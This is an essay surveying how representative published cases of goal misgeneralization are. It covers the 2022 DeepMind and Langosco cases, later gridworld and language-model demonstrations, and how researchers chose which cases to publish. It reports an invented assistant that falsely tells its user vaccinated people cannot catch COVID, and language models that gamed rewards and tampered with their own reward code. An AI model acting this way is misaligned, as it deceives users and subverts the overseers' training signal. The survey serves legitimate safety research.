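# How representative the documented cases of goal misgeneralization are

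## What a goal misgeneralization case is, and what it can be representative of

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system that received correct feedback throughout training keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Informal discussion of it goes back to at least 2016. The first experiments that showed it appeared in conference proceedings in 2022, after an earlier public version that used the term "objective robustness failure". The published evidence is still a small set of cases, and researchers built most of them to demonstrate the failure. These cases can establish whether the failure happens, but how often it happens is harder to determine, partly because "how often" can mean several things.

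### An assistant that books restaurants

The easiest case to think about is an invented one from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An AI assistant learned to schedule social events for a woman called Alice before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she met her friends in restaurants. She would ask to catch up with Bob, the assistant would offer a table at a noodle place, and she would accept. During the pandemic, Alice asks to catch up with Bob and the assistant offers the noodle place again, but she asks for a video call instead. The assistant mentions the curry she has been missing. When she says she would rather not get sick, it replies, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she gives in.

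Training here means adjusting the numbers inside a program over many examples until its outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, which many of the published cases use, the score is a reward, a number that depends on what the program did and what happened as a result. The assistant's reward isn't given in the story, so suppose it is 1 when Alice gets the kind of meeting she prefers and 0 when she does not. This reward is correct, but before the pandemic, a program that books meetings where Alice prefers them makes the same bookings and gets the same reward as one that books them in restaurants. The intended goal is to meet where Alice prefers, and meeting in restaurants is a proxy goal. The restaurant is the proxy goal's cue, meaning the feature it is based on.

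Both programs fit the training data equally well, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Training can produce either one, depending on chance, such as the random numbers the program starts from, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a model and its training method to reach some solutions rather than others.

The pandemic is the test shift, the change between training and use that makes the two goals call for different behaviour. Alice's request for a video call is a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal. (The term adapts "distinguishing levels" from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), where the situations are levels of a game.) The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of the training period, so training could not show whether it mattered. Shah and colleagues point out that every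 training period has a great many such features. Their other examples are that no major world war is under way, that clean water is cheap in developed countries, and that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

### Two definitions

The two groups that published the first experiments define the failure differently, and the difference affects what anyone would count as a case.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) requires that, in the new environment, the system's reward is low and a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed routine does. The paper makes the second condition precise by comparing two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system encountered and did. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ if the system is an "agent" pursuing some reward function. It is the average of τ's probability under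 each possible reward function, weighted by how plausible that function was beforehand. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ if the system is a "device" following a fixed rule of behaviour, and it is calculated in the same way over the possible rules. The condition is that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the system's trajectories.

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition out on a small grid maze, where both sums are feasible. One policy reliably walked to where the target had been during training and ignored where it now was. The calculated probability that this policy was an agent was 0.9999. For another policy, which had memorised a single path and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard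 to define.

Shah and colleagues set out to define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. Under their definition, the system in the new setting must be capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. They provisionally define "capable" as meaning that the system could learn to do the task well with little tuning, through the prompt or further training, compared with learning it from scratch. "Consistent with a goal" means that an observer can view the behaviour, as it stands, as performing that task well. The definition doesn't require the system to have desires or to represent the goal internally.

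Alice's assistant meets both definitions, provided that it could have set up the video call. If it could neither set one up nor quickly acquire the means to do so, its restaurant bookings would still earn low reward and look purposeful, so the case would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would exclude it as a failure of capability.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and stricter definition. The system must behave optimally for the training objective in the training situations. In the new situations, it must behave optimally for some other objective and very badly for the original one. This definition suits a proof, but few trained systems do anything optimally, so using it to classify real cases would probably exclude nearly all of them.

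None of this determines which goal the system has. "Hold meetings in restaurants", "go to the noodle place" and "get Alice out of the house" all fit the dialogue. Langosco and colleagues say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible proxy exists. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it makes goal misgeneralization easier to label after the fact than to predict.

### What the definitions leave out

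An assistant could also keep booking restaurants through a pandemic because its developers had set the reward at one point per restaurant bill paid. The fault would then lie with the reward, which favours the bookings. This is specification gaming, in which a system does something unwanted that its feedback rewarded. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the reward, which is high when the reward is badly specified and low in goal misgeneralization. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), attributes specification gaming to a flawed specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one. The plan also describes specification gaming as "a very common phenomenon", with numerous examples, but defines goal misgeneralization without stating how common it is.

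The two assistants behave the same way. Telling them apart requires knowing what score the developers' reward would have given to a restaurant booking in a pandemic, and training never produced such a score. In a computer game, anyone can compute the missing score, because the reward is code that can be run on any situation. When the reward comes from people's judgments, someone has to guess what those people would have said. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the reward signal is reliable on distinguishing levels, but cautions that real reward functions may be wrong in just such corner cases.

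One failure can also have both causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment in which training gave language models opportunities for minor gaming, such as telling users what they want to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code of their own reward function. Such a failure is hard to classify in a tally that assigns each failure to a single cause.

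Plain loss of competence is easier to exclude. If the assistant responded to its first request for a video call by sending blank invitations, nobody would attribute a goal to it, and the case would meet neither definition. The distinction matters because competent pursuit of the wrong goal can do more harm than incompetence. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that competently followed a misleading partner accumulated a large negative reward, whereas doing nothing or acting at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1.

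### Three rates

Someone who calls the known cases representative is claiming that some rate among them resembles a rate in a wider population. They could mean any of at least three populations, which are easy to confuse.

The wrong-goal rate is how often a system learns the wrong goal when training leaves two goals open. Its unit is a training run, and part of the sample is easy to collect by repeating the run with different seeds (the numbers that set each run's random choices) and counting how often the system learns the wrong goal. But Shah and colleagues expect that inductive biases will typically make one of the two goals much more likely than the other. If they are right, most set-ups will give the same result nearly every time, and we will learn a lot about one set-up from a hundred seeds but little about the next. Estimating the wrong-goal rate therefore requires many different set-ups,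 chosen by someone who did not know how they would turn out.

The second rate, the fixed-feature share, is the proportion of features held constant in training that produce the failure when varied. Shah and colleagues propose this measure for future work. For Alice's assistant, one would list what never changed before the pandemic, change each item in turn, and count the changes after which the assistant competently pursued the wrong goal. The result depends on what goes on the list, which could include the absence of a pandemic, Alice's home city, her being single, and the colour of the restaurant's door. Most features like the door's colour will have no effect, so adding more of them can make the share as small as one likes. A usable sample would need a rule, accepted by people other than the experimenter, for choosing features, such as using the changes that actually occurred in the five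 years after some system's release. It would also need a rule for combinations, since two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

Another quantity is the deployment share, the fraction of failures in deployed products that are goal misgeneralization rather than specification gaming, lost competence, ordinary bugs or misuse. Estimating it requires a log of failures compiled without regard to cause, and a diagnosis of each one. Diagnosis is difficult because the definitions are hard to apply to products whose training is not public. A collection of confirmed examples of goal misgeneralization, however large, cannot replace the log because it omits failures with other causes.

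These rates can be far apart. Roughly, the chance that a given system shows the failure over a year of use is

P(training left a second goal open) × P(system learned the wrong goal, given that) × P(a distinguishing situation came up, given both).

As an invented example, if training leaves half of all systems able to learn a second goal, 80% of those learn it, and 1% of those meet a situation during the year where the two goals lead to different behavior, then 0.4% of all systems fail this way that year. Someone who measured only the middle term would report an 80% failure rate, even though the failure would rarely be seen in deployed products. Working out what share of deployment failures the 0.4% represents also requires the rate of all other failures.

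The fixed-feature share is relevant mostly to the last term, and only loosely, because some features change much more often in the world than others. One feature that changes every week matters more than fifty that change once a century.

### Existence and frequency

The published experiments tested whether a system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct and it performs well. A single case is an existence proof that it can, however artificial the case is, provided that the feedback was correct and the system kept its skills. Estimating how often this happens requires cases drawn from a stated population by a rule that ignores the outcome, with negative results counting as much as positive ones.

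Shah and colleagues write that they deliberately designed many of their examples to display the failure, so these "do not provide much information" on how likely it is in practice. Of the five cases they present as new, they class three as hand-designed and two as found "in the wild", and they label one of those two only a possible example. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, DeepMind's summary for general readers, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) again invite follow-up work on how likely the failure is.

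Why designed cases carry so little information about frequency is a matter of arithmetic. Imagine a researcher who is free to try up to fifty set-ups and needs one that shows the failure. If 5% of such set-ups would show it, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If 95% would, the chance is as good as 100%. The published demonstration looks the same in both worlds and is almost equally probable in both, so reading it should barely move anyone's estimate between 5% and 95%. It does count against a rate of one in a million. (The fifty attempts are invented, and nobody has to hide anything for the point to hold. Someone with good intuitions about which set-ups will work gets the same result at the first try.)

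The theory has the same limit. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that goal misgeneralization needs. Training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They think real problems easily meet both conditions, but call them "by no means sufficient", because a system that could learn the proxy may still learn the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about a training method that may output any system that is optimal on the training situations. If those situations are also consistent with a second goal that diverges badly from the intended one elsewhere, the method may output a system that misgeneralizes. This conclusion is only a possibility because the lemma assumes only that the method may output any of the optimal systems. It assigns no probabilities to them, so it can't be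 used to derive a rate of misgeneralization. A training method with a strong bias towards intended goals could meet the lemma's premises and still almost never misgeneralize.

Official summaries also establish only that goal misgeneralization can occur. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain it with one experiment, in which an agent ignored a coin that the researchers had moved. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, scored recent studies on eight properties that might contribute to humans losing control of AI systems, and rated goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible". By plausibility they mean the quality and direction of the evidence, and they say that it is not a probability. They had scored only one study for this property, from 2025, and they doubted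 that it showed goal misgeneralization because the behaviour might have been random or inconsistent. They also complained that the property is poorly defined. They describe the specification as changing at deployment, whereas in Shah and colleagues' account the specification stays the same and the system's goal departs from it. In the example of Alice's meetings, the specification is to hold them where she prefers, both before and during the pandemic.

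## How the published cases were built

The two papers from 2022 present nine cases, four from Langosco and colleagues and five from Shah and colleagues. In every case, the intended goal and the proxy goal are correlated during training, and a shift at test time breaks that correlation. Either the correlation or the shift can be artificial while the other is not, so the table below lists them separately.

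A training correlation is planted if researchers put it there to show the failure, inherited if it came with a benchmark or an agent that already existed, and incidental if nobody intended it. The correlation is perfect if following the proxy goal never reduced the system's reward in training.

| Case | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Source of the training correlation | Perfect in training? | Who supplied the test shift |
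|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Go to the right-hand end of the level | Inherited from the benchmark | Yes | Researchers, who moved the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Reach the upper right corner | Planted | Yes | Researchers, who moved the cheese |
| Maze with a yellow line | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | Planted | Yes | Researchers, who separated colour from shape |
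| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Planted | No | Researchers, who reversed the ratio of keys to chests |
| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Planted, through short episodes | No | Researchers, who lengthened the episodes, and the agent, which destroyed the monsters |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Planted, through the regrowth rule | Arguably, until the agent became skilled | The agent |
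| Gopher arithmetic | Work out the answer with as few questions as possible | Ask a question, then work out the answer | Planted | Yes in the examples, but the instructions pointed the other way | Researchers, who removed the unknowns |
| Cultural Transmission | Visit spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Inherited from an existing agent | Yes, while a partner was present | Researchers, who brought in a misleading partner |
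| InstructGPT | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when harmful | Incidental, if it existed | Unknown | Whoever asked the question |

The last row describes InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on people's preferences, giving advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues call this only a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization. The proxy goals in the first four rows are Langosco and colleagues' hypotheses about what their agents learned.

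The nine cases exclude some other material in the two papers. Langosco and colleagues tried out their definition in a small grid maze without a learned agent. They generated the paths by rule and designed one set to imitate a misgeneralizing agent. Shah and colleagues' appendices contain an invented flight-booking assistant, a repeat of CoinRun, and some image classifiers from earlier research that they reinterpret as goal misgeneralization.

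### Four games from one benchmark

Langosco and colleagues adapted all four of their cases from Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the suite, whose main purpose is to measure how well agents generalize. A program generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Langosco and colleagues' standard training run used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. The levels varied widely, but not in the features needed to distinguish the intended goal from the one the agents learned.

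In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the level generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles but always puts the coin at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore didn't have to create the link between the coin and the end of the level. They trained the agent on the game's usual layout and changed only the test levels, where they put the coin in a random place the player could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

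This makes CoinRun better evidence than the other Procgen cases about how a misleading correlation gets into training. Its designers wanted the game to test generalization, but they still left the reward in a fixed position. This is easy to do. Ninja, another Procgen game, has much the same layout, with a mushroom at the end of the level instead of a coin.

The coin was also usually next to a wall, so "go to the wall" would explain the agent's behaviour as well as "go right". To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "go right". But the critic, the part of the learning system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different proxy for the coin.

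*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accepts that this kind of demonstration shows the failure can occur when the training data is very different from the test data, but sees no evidence in it about more realistic settings. CoinRun fits the description "very different" in only one respect. Its training and test levels look alike except for the position of one object, but that position never varied in training, and it was the only thing that could have shown the agent which goal was right. It is fair to ask whether realistic settings contain shifts like that, and CoinRun can't answer the question.

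In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own levels and changed the test, but in Maze they changed the training levels and tested on the benchmark's own game. In that game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese in a random spot. Adopting an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, they fixed the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training. When they returned to random positions at test time, the mouse ran to the corner. Only CoinRun therefore shows a proxy that nobody set out to create, although the two cases look almost identical in a summary.

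For the other version of Maze, the researchers replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so that the agent could not rely on position to find it. They then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. Langosco and colleagues count this as a failure "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". But training rewarded a yellow line, and neither object in the test is a yellow line. In CoinRun, the game's code defines the coin as the goal, wherever it is. Here the researchers stipulated the intended goal, and if they had stipulated "yellow things", the same behaviour would have passed. The case shows clearly that training was consistent with two goals, but it is a weaker example of an agent getting its goal wrong.

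Of the four cases, only Keys and Chests had a visibly imperfect proxy. Matthew Barnett suggested the environment in 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, a Procgen game about opening locks with keys. The agent collects keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so there was always a chest for each key and every key was worth collecting. But training did penalise the purest form of the proxy goal, because an agent that collected keys without opening any chests would have earned no reward.

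The test levels in Heist had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. That display came with the game, and I suspect nobody expected it to affect the agent's behavior.

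### Gridworlds in which the agent changes its own surroundings

A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Shah and colleagues built two to show that an agent's own actions can cause a test shift.

Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple is worth 1 point. The agent loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points by themselves. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone.

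The researchers trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. In the longer episodes, trained agents often destroy all the monsters, and the agent trained on short episodes then continues to favor shields over apples, though not exclusively. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and the fully misgeneralized one.

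"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" also points out that the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone had the information it needed to learn the right goal. In training, it got points for eating some apples and never for picking up a shield. The correlation between collecting shields and scoring well was therefore imperfect, and the agent failed because overvaluing shields lost it few points in 25 steps. The researchers caused this failure just by choosing a short episode, which developers might also do for ordinary reasons such as saving computing time.

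In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for every tree it chops on a board with room for ten. Whenever fewer than ten are standing, a new one can grow, and the chance of that depends on *n*, the number left:

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)).

The chance of regrowth is about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five, and 9% with one. With none, the logarithm is zero, so the chance falls to its minimum of one in a million. Cutting the last tree slows regrowth by a factor of nearly 90,000. An agent that leaves a few trees standing can keep earning points indefinitely.

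The agent learns continuously and the board never resets, so there is no separate test. At first the agent moves at random and seldom chops trees, so the board stays nearly full and chopping faster always increases its reward. It becomes good at chopping before it has any reason to hold back, so it clears the board, gets almost no reward for a long period, and eventually learns to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back.

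Shah and colleagues attribute the misgeneralized goal to the agent at its first peak of reward, just before the collapse. Until then, speed and reward were arguably perfectly correlated. The agent could simply have been halfway through learning its task, and its later recovery gives that reading some support. Still, this is the only one of the nine cases in which nobody changed anything between the good behaviour and the bad. The regrowth rule is artificial, but the shift came from the agent's growing skill.

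### Ten worked examples for a language model

The arithmetic case involves no reinforcement learning. Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, received a prompt containing ten worked dialogues. In each, a person asks the computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks for the value of each letter before answering. These examples take the place of training, and nobody adjusted the model's parameters for the task.

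The researchers then tried expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, the model generally asked the right number of questions. With none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked for the value of 6 and answered 8 only after the user supplied that value.

The researchers deliberately gave all ten examples exactly two unknowns, so asking before answering was always right. But the prompt opened by describing a computer that could handle expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and would give the value once it knew all the variables. The prompt thus stated the intended goal in plain English, but the model followed the pattern in the examples instead. Training underspecified the goal less here than in the mazes, where nothing indicated that the goal was the cheese rather than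 the corner.

Gopher was also less reliably competent than the game-playing agents, and it seemed better at asking questions than at arithmetic. In one published transcript with a single unknown, it asked for the value of *u*, was told it was −4, and gave 6 + *u* as −4 instead of 2.

### A partner that always knew the way

Cultural Transmission is the only firm case that Shah and colleagues count as found in the wild. It came from a project with a different aim. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) wanted to build an agent that could learn from a companion on the spot, as people do. The agent moves around a simulated landscape with coloured spheres. It earns a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses one for each wrong sphere. The agent isn't told the order, so it has to find it by trial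 and error or by watching someone who knows it.

Watching an expert is a much easier way to find a correct order than guessing. Each game has two correct orders, one the reverse of the other, so the chance of guessing one is 2/(n − 1)! with *n* spheres, or 1 in 12 with five. During training, a scripted expert with access to the right answer often accompanied the agent and sometimes dropped out partway through, so that the agent had to remember the route. The team also gave the agent a side task of predicting the expert's position, to draw its attention to the expert.

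During training, following the partner was correct whenever it was present. The team's regular progress checks didn't include a case where following was wrong either, because the partners in them were recordings of a team member who knew the right order. Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its rewards.

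This case was only partly found "in the wild." The agent already existed, and the team had not put the expert there to demonstrate a failure. Shah and colleagues thank Edward Hughes, one of the agent's creators, for drawing their attention to the case. But the misleading partner was added deliberately, and it was about as misleading as a partner can be.

It is also debatable whose intentions count. Shah and colleagues take the intended goal to be visiting the spheres in the right order, which is what the reward measured. The Cultural General Intelligence Team wanted to produce an agent that imitates, and supplied the expert, the dropouts and the side task for that purpose. For that team, following a partner was closer to the goal than to a proxy. The team presumably didn't want the agent to follow a partner into repeated losses, so the case still counts as goal misgeneralization. But the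 correlation between following a partner and earning reward was neither accidental nor planted, so "inherited" is the closest label for it.

### Counting the planted correlations

Contrary to a common summary of these experiments, most of the nine cases do not plant a perfect correlation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes close to that summary when it describes Langosco and colleagues' games as modified versions of Procgen in which training contained no distinguishing levels.

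| Question | Number of the nine cases | Which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors design the experiment to show the failure? | 7 | All except Cultural Transmission and InstructGPT |
| Did they plant the training correlation? | 6 | The two Mazes, Keys and Chests, the two gridworlds, Gopher arithmetic |
| Did they plant it, and was it perfect? | 3, or 4 with Tree Gridworld | The two Mazes, Gopher arithmetic |
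| Was it perfect, whatever its source? | 5, or 6 with Tree Gridworld | The two Mazes, Gopher arithmetic, CoinRun, Cultural Transmission |

The figure of seven is based on the papers' own descriptions. It includes CoinRun, which was designed to demonstrate the failure, although nobody had created its correlation for that purpose. Much of the confusion probably arises because people easily mistake the true claim that most cases were built to show the failure for the false claim that most cases planted a perfect correlation.

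On the stricter reading of Gopher arithmetic, the written instructions make the correlation imperfect, which would lower the count further. On any reasonable reading, there are fewer than five perfect planted correlations.

Keys and Chests shows why people can disagree about whether a proxy was perfectly correlated with the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with their other games, in which the correlation was perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* treats its own version, with 3 keys and 10 chests in training, as "approximately non-distinguishing". Both descriptions are accurate. An agent that only collected keys would have failed in training, but one that opened chests and cared too much about keys would have lost almost no reward. The weaker claim that training rarely punished the proxy goal holds for all eight firm cases.

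Not all of the evidence can be dismissed as a product of perfect, artificial correlations. The failure occurred without a perfect correlation in both Monster Gridworld and Keys and Chests, and the correlations in CoinRun and Cultural Transmission were not planted.

The test shifts are easier to criticize as artificial. In six of the eight firm cases the researchers supplied the shift entirely, and in Monster Gridworld they supplied the longer episodes that let it happen. Only in Tree Gridworld did the shift happen without intervention, but there the researchers had planted the correlation. So no firm case has a correlation and a shift that both arose without being arranged, and that is the kind of case one would most want to see before drawing conclusions about products in use.

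The nine cases also amount to fewer than nine independent observations. Four share a benchmark, a learning algorithm and a network design, and Monster Gridworld and Tree Gridworld share another algorithm. If one of those algorithms favoured simple cues such as corners and colours, several cases would reflect that one bias.

### Demonstrations since 2022

Later demonstrations are harder to list because authors use the term loosely and many papers mention the failure without producing it. The ones below come from five searches of the preprint server arXiv for the term itself, phrases researchers use for similar failures in language models, and the training method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The searches did not cover forums, news reports or the rest of the web, so there are certainly others.

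*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds three gridworlds, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adds a case study, also in a gridworld. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a new language-model case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, but they use the term "generalization failures" rather than "goal misgeneralization".

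| Case | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Source of the training correlation | Perfect in training? | Who supplied the test shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Planted | Adjustable | Researchers |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Planted | Adjustable | Researchers |
| Keys and Chests, rebuilt | Open chests | Collect keys | Planted | Adjustable, and approximate at best | Researchers |
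| DistShift | Reach the goal square and avoid lava | Go to the top right corner | Inherited from an environment built to test for such failures | Yes | Researchers |
| Alice and Bob | Answer every question | Answer only questions with the training label | Planted, together with the competing behaviours | Yes | Researchers |

The three gridworlds from 2025 closely resemble Langosco and colleagues' games. In each, a mouse moves around a maze of 15 by 15 squares. One maze has cheese in a corner, another has cheese on a dish, and the third has keys and chests. The advance is that the strength of the correlation is adjustable. One program generates levels in which the proxy goal does no harm, another generates distinguishing levels, and each training level comes from the second program with probability α. At α = 0.01, for example, about one training level in a hundred is a distinguishing level.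 The experiments cover values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, as well as 0 and 1, and all the test levels are distinguishing levels.

This design is good for measuring how strong a correlation has to be to cause the failure. It is no better than the older games for estimating how often the failure occurs elsewhere, because a paper that compares remedies needs set-ups where ordinary training fails.

The DistShift case in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* may not be goal misgeneralization. During training, the goal square is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The paper trains a policy in the form of a decision tree, and reading the tree was enough to see that the agent had not learned the general task. When the goal or the lava moves, the agent "gets stuck". Shah and colleagues use almost the same words for their example of lost competence, in which the Cultural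 Transmission agent got stuck near the top of the map after they turned its view upside down. "Gets stuck" could describe an agent that walked to the old corner and waited there, which would be goal misgeneralization, or one that stalled in front of relocated lava, which would not.

Other work also uses the term more loosely. Langosco and colleagues require both diverse training and a proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) credits its definition to them but requires either a proxy or training that is not diverse enough. Narrow training can easily produce an agent that stops performing competently in new environments, so the looser wording makes it easy to mistake that failure for goal misgeneralization, which the original definition was meant to prevent.

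*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents through more than 100 pipelines and tests each agent in more than 250 environments outside its training. The aim is to predict from the pipeline how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar environment. Researchers still designed these environments, but a study of this kind can record both intended and unintended goals, whereas a demonstration of goal misgeneralization needs an unintended one.

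Barzdukas and colleagues go furthest in the opposite direction, planting the competing behaviours as well as the correlation. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on 1,500 transcripts built from 375 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared once with the label "Distribution: A" and once with the label "Distribution: B". For each version they wrote one reply from "Alice", who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and one from "Bob", who does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

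The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only for correct answers. It became Alice almost every time. On identical questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training under label B instead had the opposite effect.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the model follows policy *i* with probability *wᵢ*, and that this policy earns an average reward *rᵢ* on the training tasks. The model's overall average is then r̄ = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*. If each probability depends on an adjustable score in the usual way (a softmax, which makes *wᵢ* proportional to the exponential of the score), then training that climbs the gradient of r̄ changes the score of policy *i* at the rate

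wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Policies that do better than average gain and the others lose, until only the best on the training tasks are left. The formula does not include what a policy does on other tasks. If two policies tie for best, the gap between their scores changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄), where r* is the reward they share, so whichever starts ahead pulls further ahead. Barzdukas and colleagues prove both results for this idealised model. Such a tie occurs when training leaves two goals open, and the outcome then depends on what the model was inclined to do before reinforcement learning began.

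As an example of goal misgeneralization, the experiment has two weaknesses. None of the transcripts came from a character who answers under both labels, so the intended behaviour was not among the options training could select. Refusing is also a poor sign that a model is competently pursuing a goal, since it takes no skill. One variation gives better evidence of competence because the unhelpful reply is the letter after the correct one (B for A, C for B), which a model can give consistently only if it knows the right answer. This variation showed the same overall pattern.

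Another variation uses dates as the cue. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect their examples to resemble natural failures closely, and offer them as existence proofs and test material for other methods.

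The table omits emergent misalignment, a more famous effect in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject makes it behave badly across many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses it alongside goal misgeneralization under the heading "unintended misgeneralization", but uses separate names for them. The distinction is justified because many of the datasets that produce emergent misalignment consist of things like harmful advice or examples of gaming a reward, and a model that learns bad behaviour from those did not receive correct feedback.

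## How cases come to be chosen for publication

Before a case of goal misgeneralization is published, researchers have chosen which ideas to try, adjusted the set-ups that did not work, and dropped the results that did not convince them. A partial record of this process exists for DeepMind's five cases. Someone asked in an online discussion how much coaxing the results had needed, and one author replied from memory, warning that some details were probably wrong.

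### The attempts behind the DeepMind cases

The Cultural Transmission and InstructGPT cases took no special effort to produce, because both systems already existed. The three cases the researchers built took very different amounts of work.

For Monster Gridworld, the researchers knew from the start that they wanted an agent to overvalue shields, but they had to change the set-up "quite a bit" to get clean results. At first the agents dodged monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In the published version, each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. Some agents also wandered almost at random. The author was unsure why, but thought the board may have been so crowded with apples and shields that planning a route brought little benefit. If so, the remedy was probably fewer objects or a larger board.

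Tree Gridworld was meant to show the same failure in an agent that never stops learning. The researchers could not find a learning algorithm that worked, and the agent typically did not learn to collect shields. They eventually realised that they could remove the shields and still show a similar problem. The agent began to learn in the simpler world, and a little more tuning produced the result. The published failure, in which the agent cuts down all its trees, therefore differs slightly from the one they set out to produce.

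The arithmetic case, which worked immediately, came from the idea that a system which must gather information to do a task might come to value gathering it for its own sake.

The researchers also tried "lots of other things" that were never good enough for the paper. The author described only one. The idea was that a language model that summarizes news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and might then invent facts when it summarizes essays that contain none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing the wrong goal, and the researchers dropped the idea.

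In the first version, agents did well in training without shields. The researchers then made the monsters faster, which ruled out that strategy. This is a reasonable way to design a demonstration, since an agent won't overvalue shields it never needed. But it means the published board is one of several the researchers tried, and they kept it because the failure appeared there.

### What the three requirements remove

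Shah and colleagues required that the system in each example behave well in training but badly in a new situation, visibly retain clear capabilities there, and have a goal that an observer can attribute to it. They count a goal as attributable if the system scores close to the best possible on some non-trivial task in the new situation.

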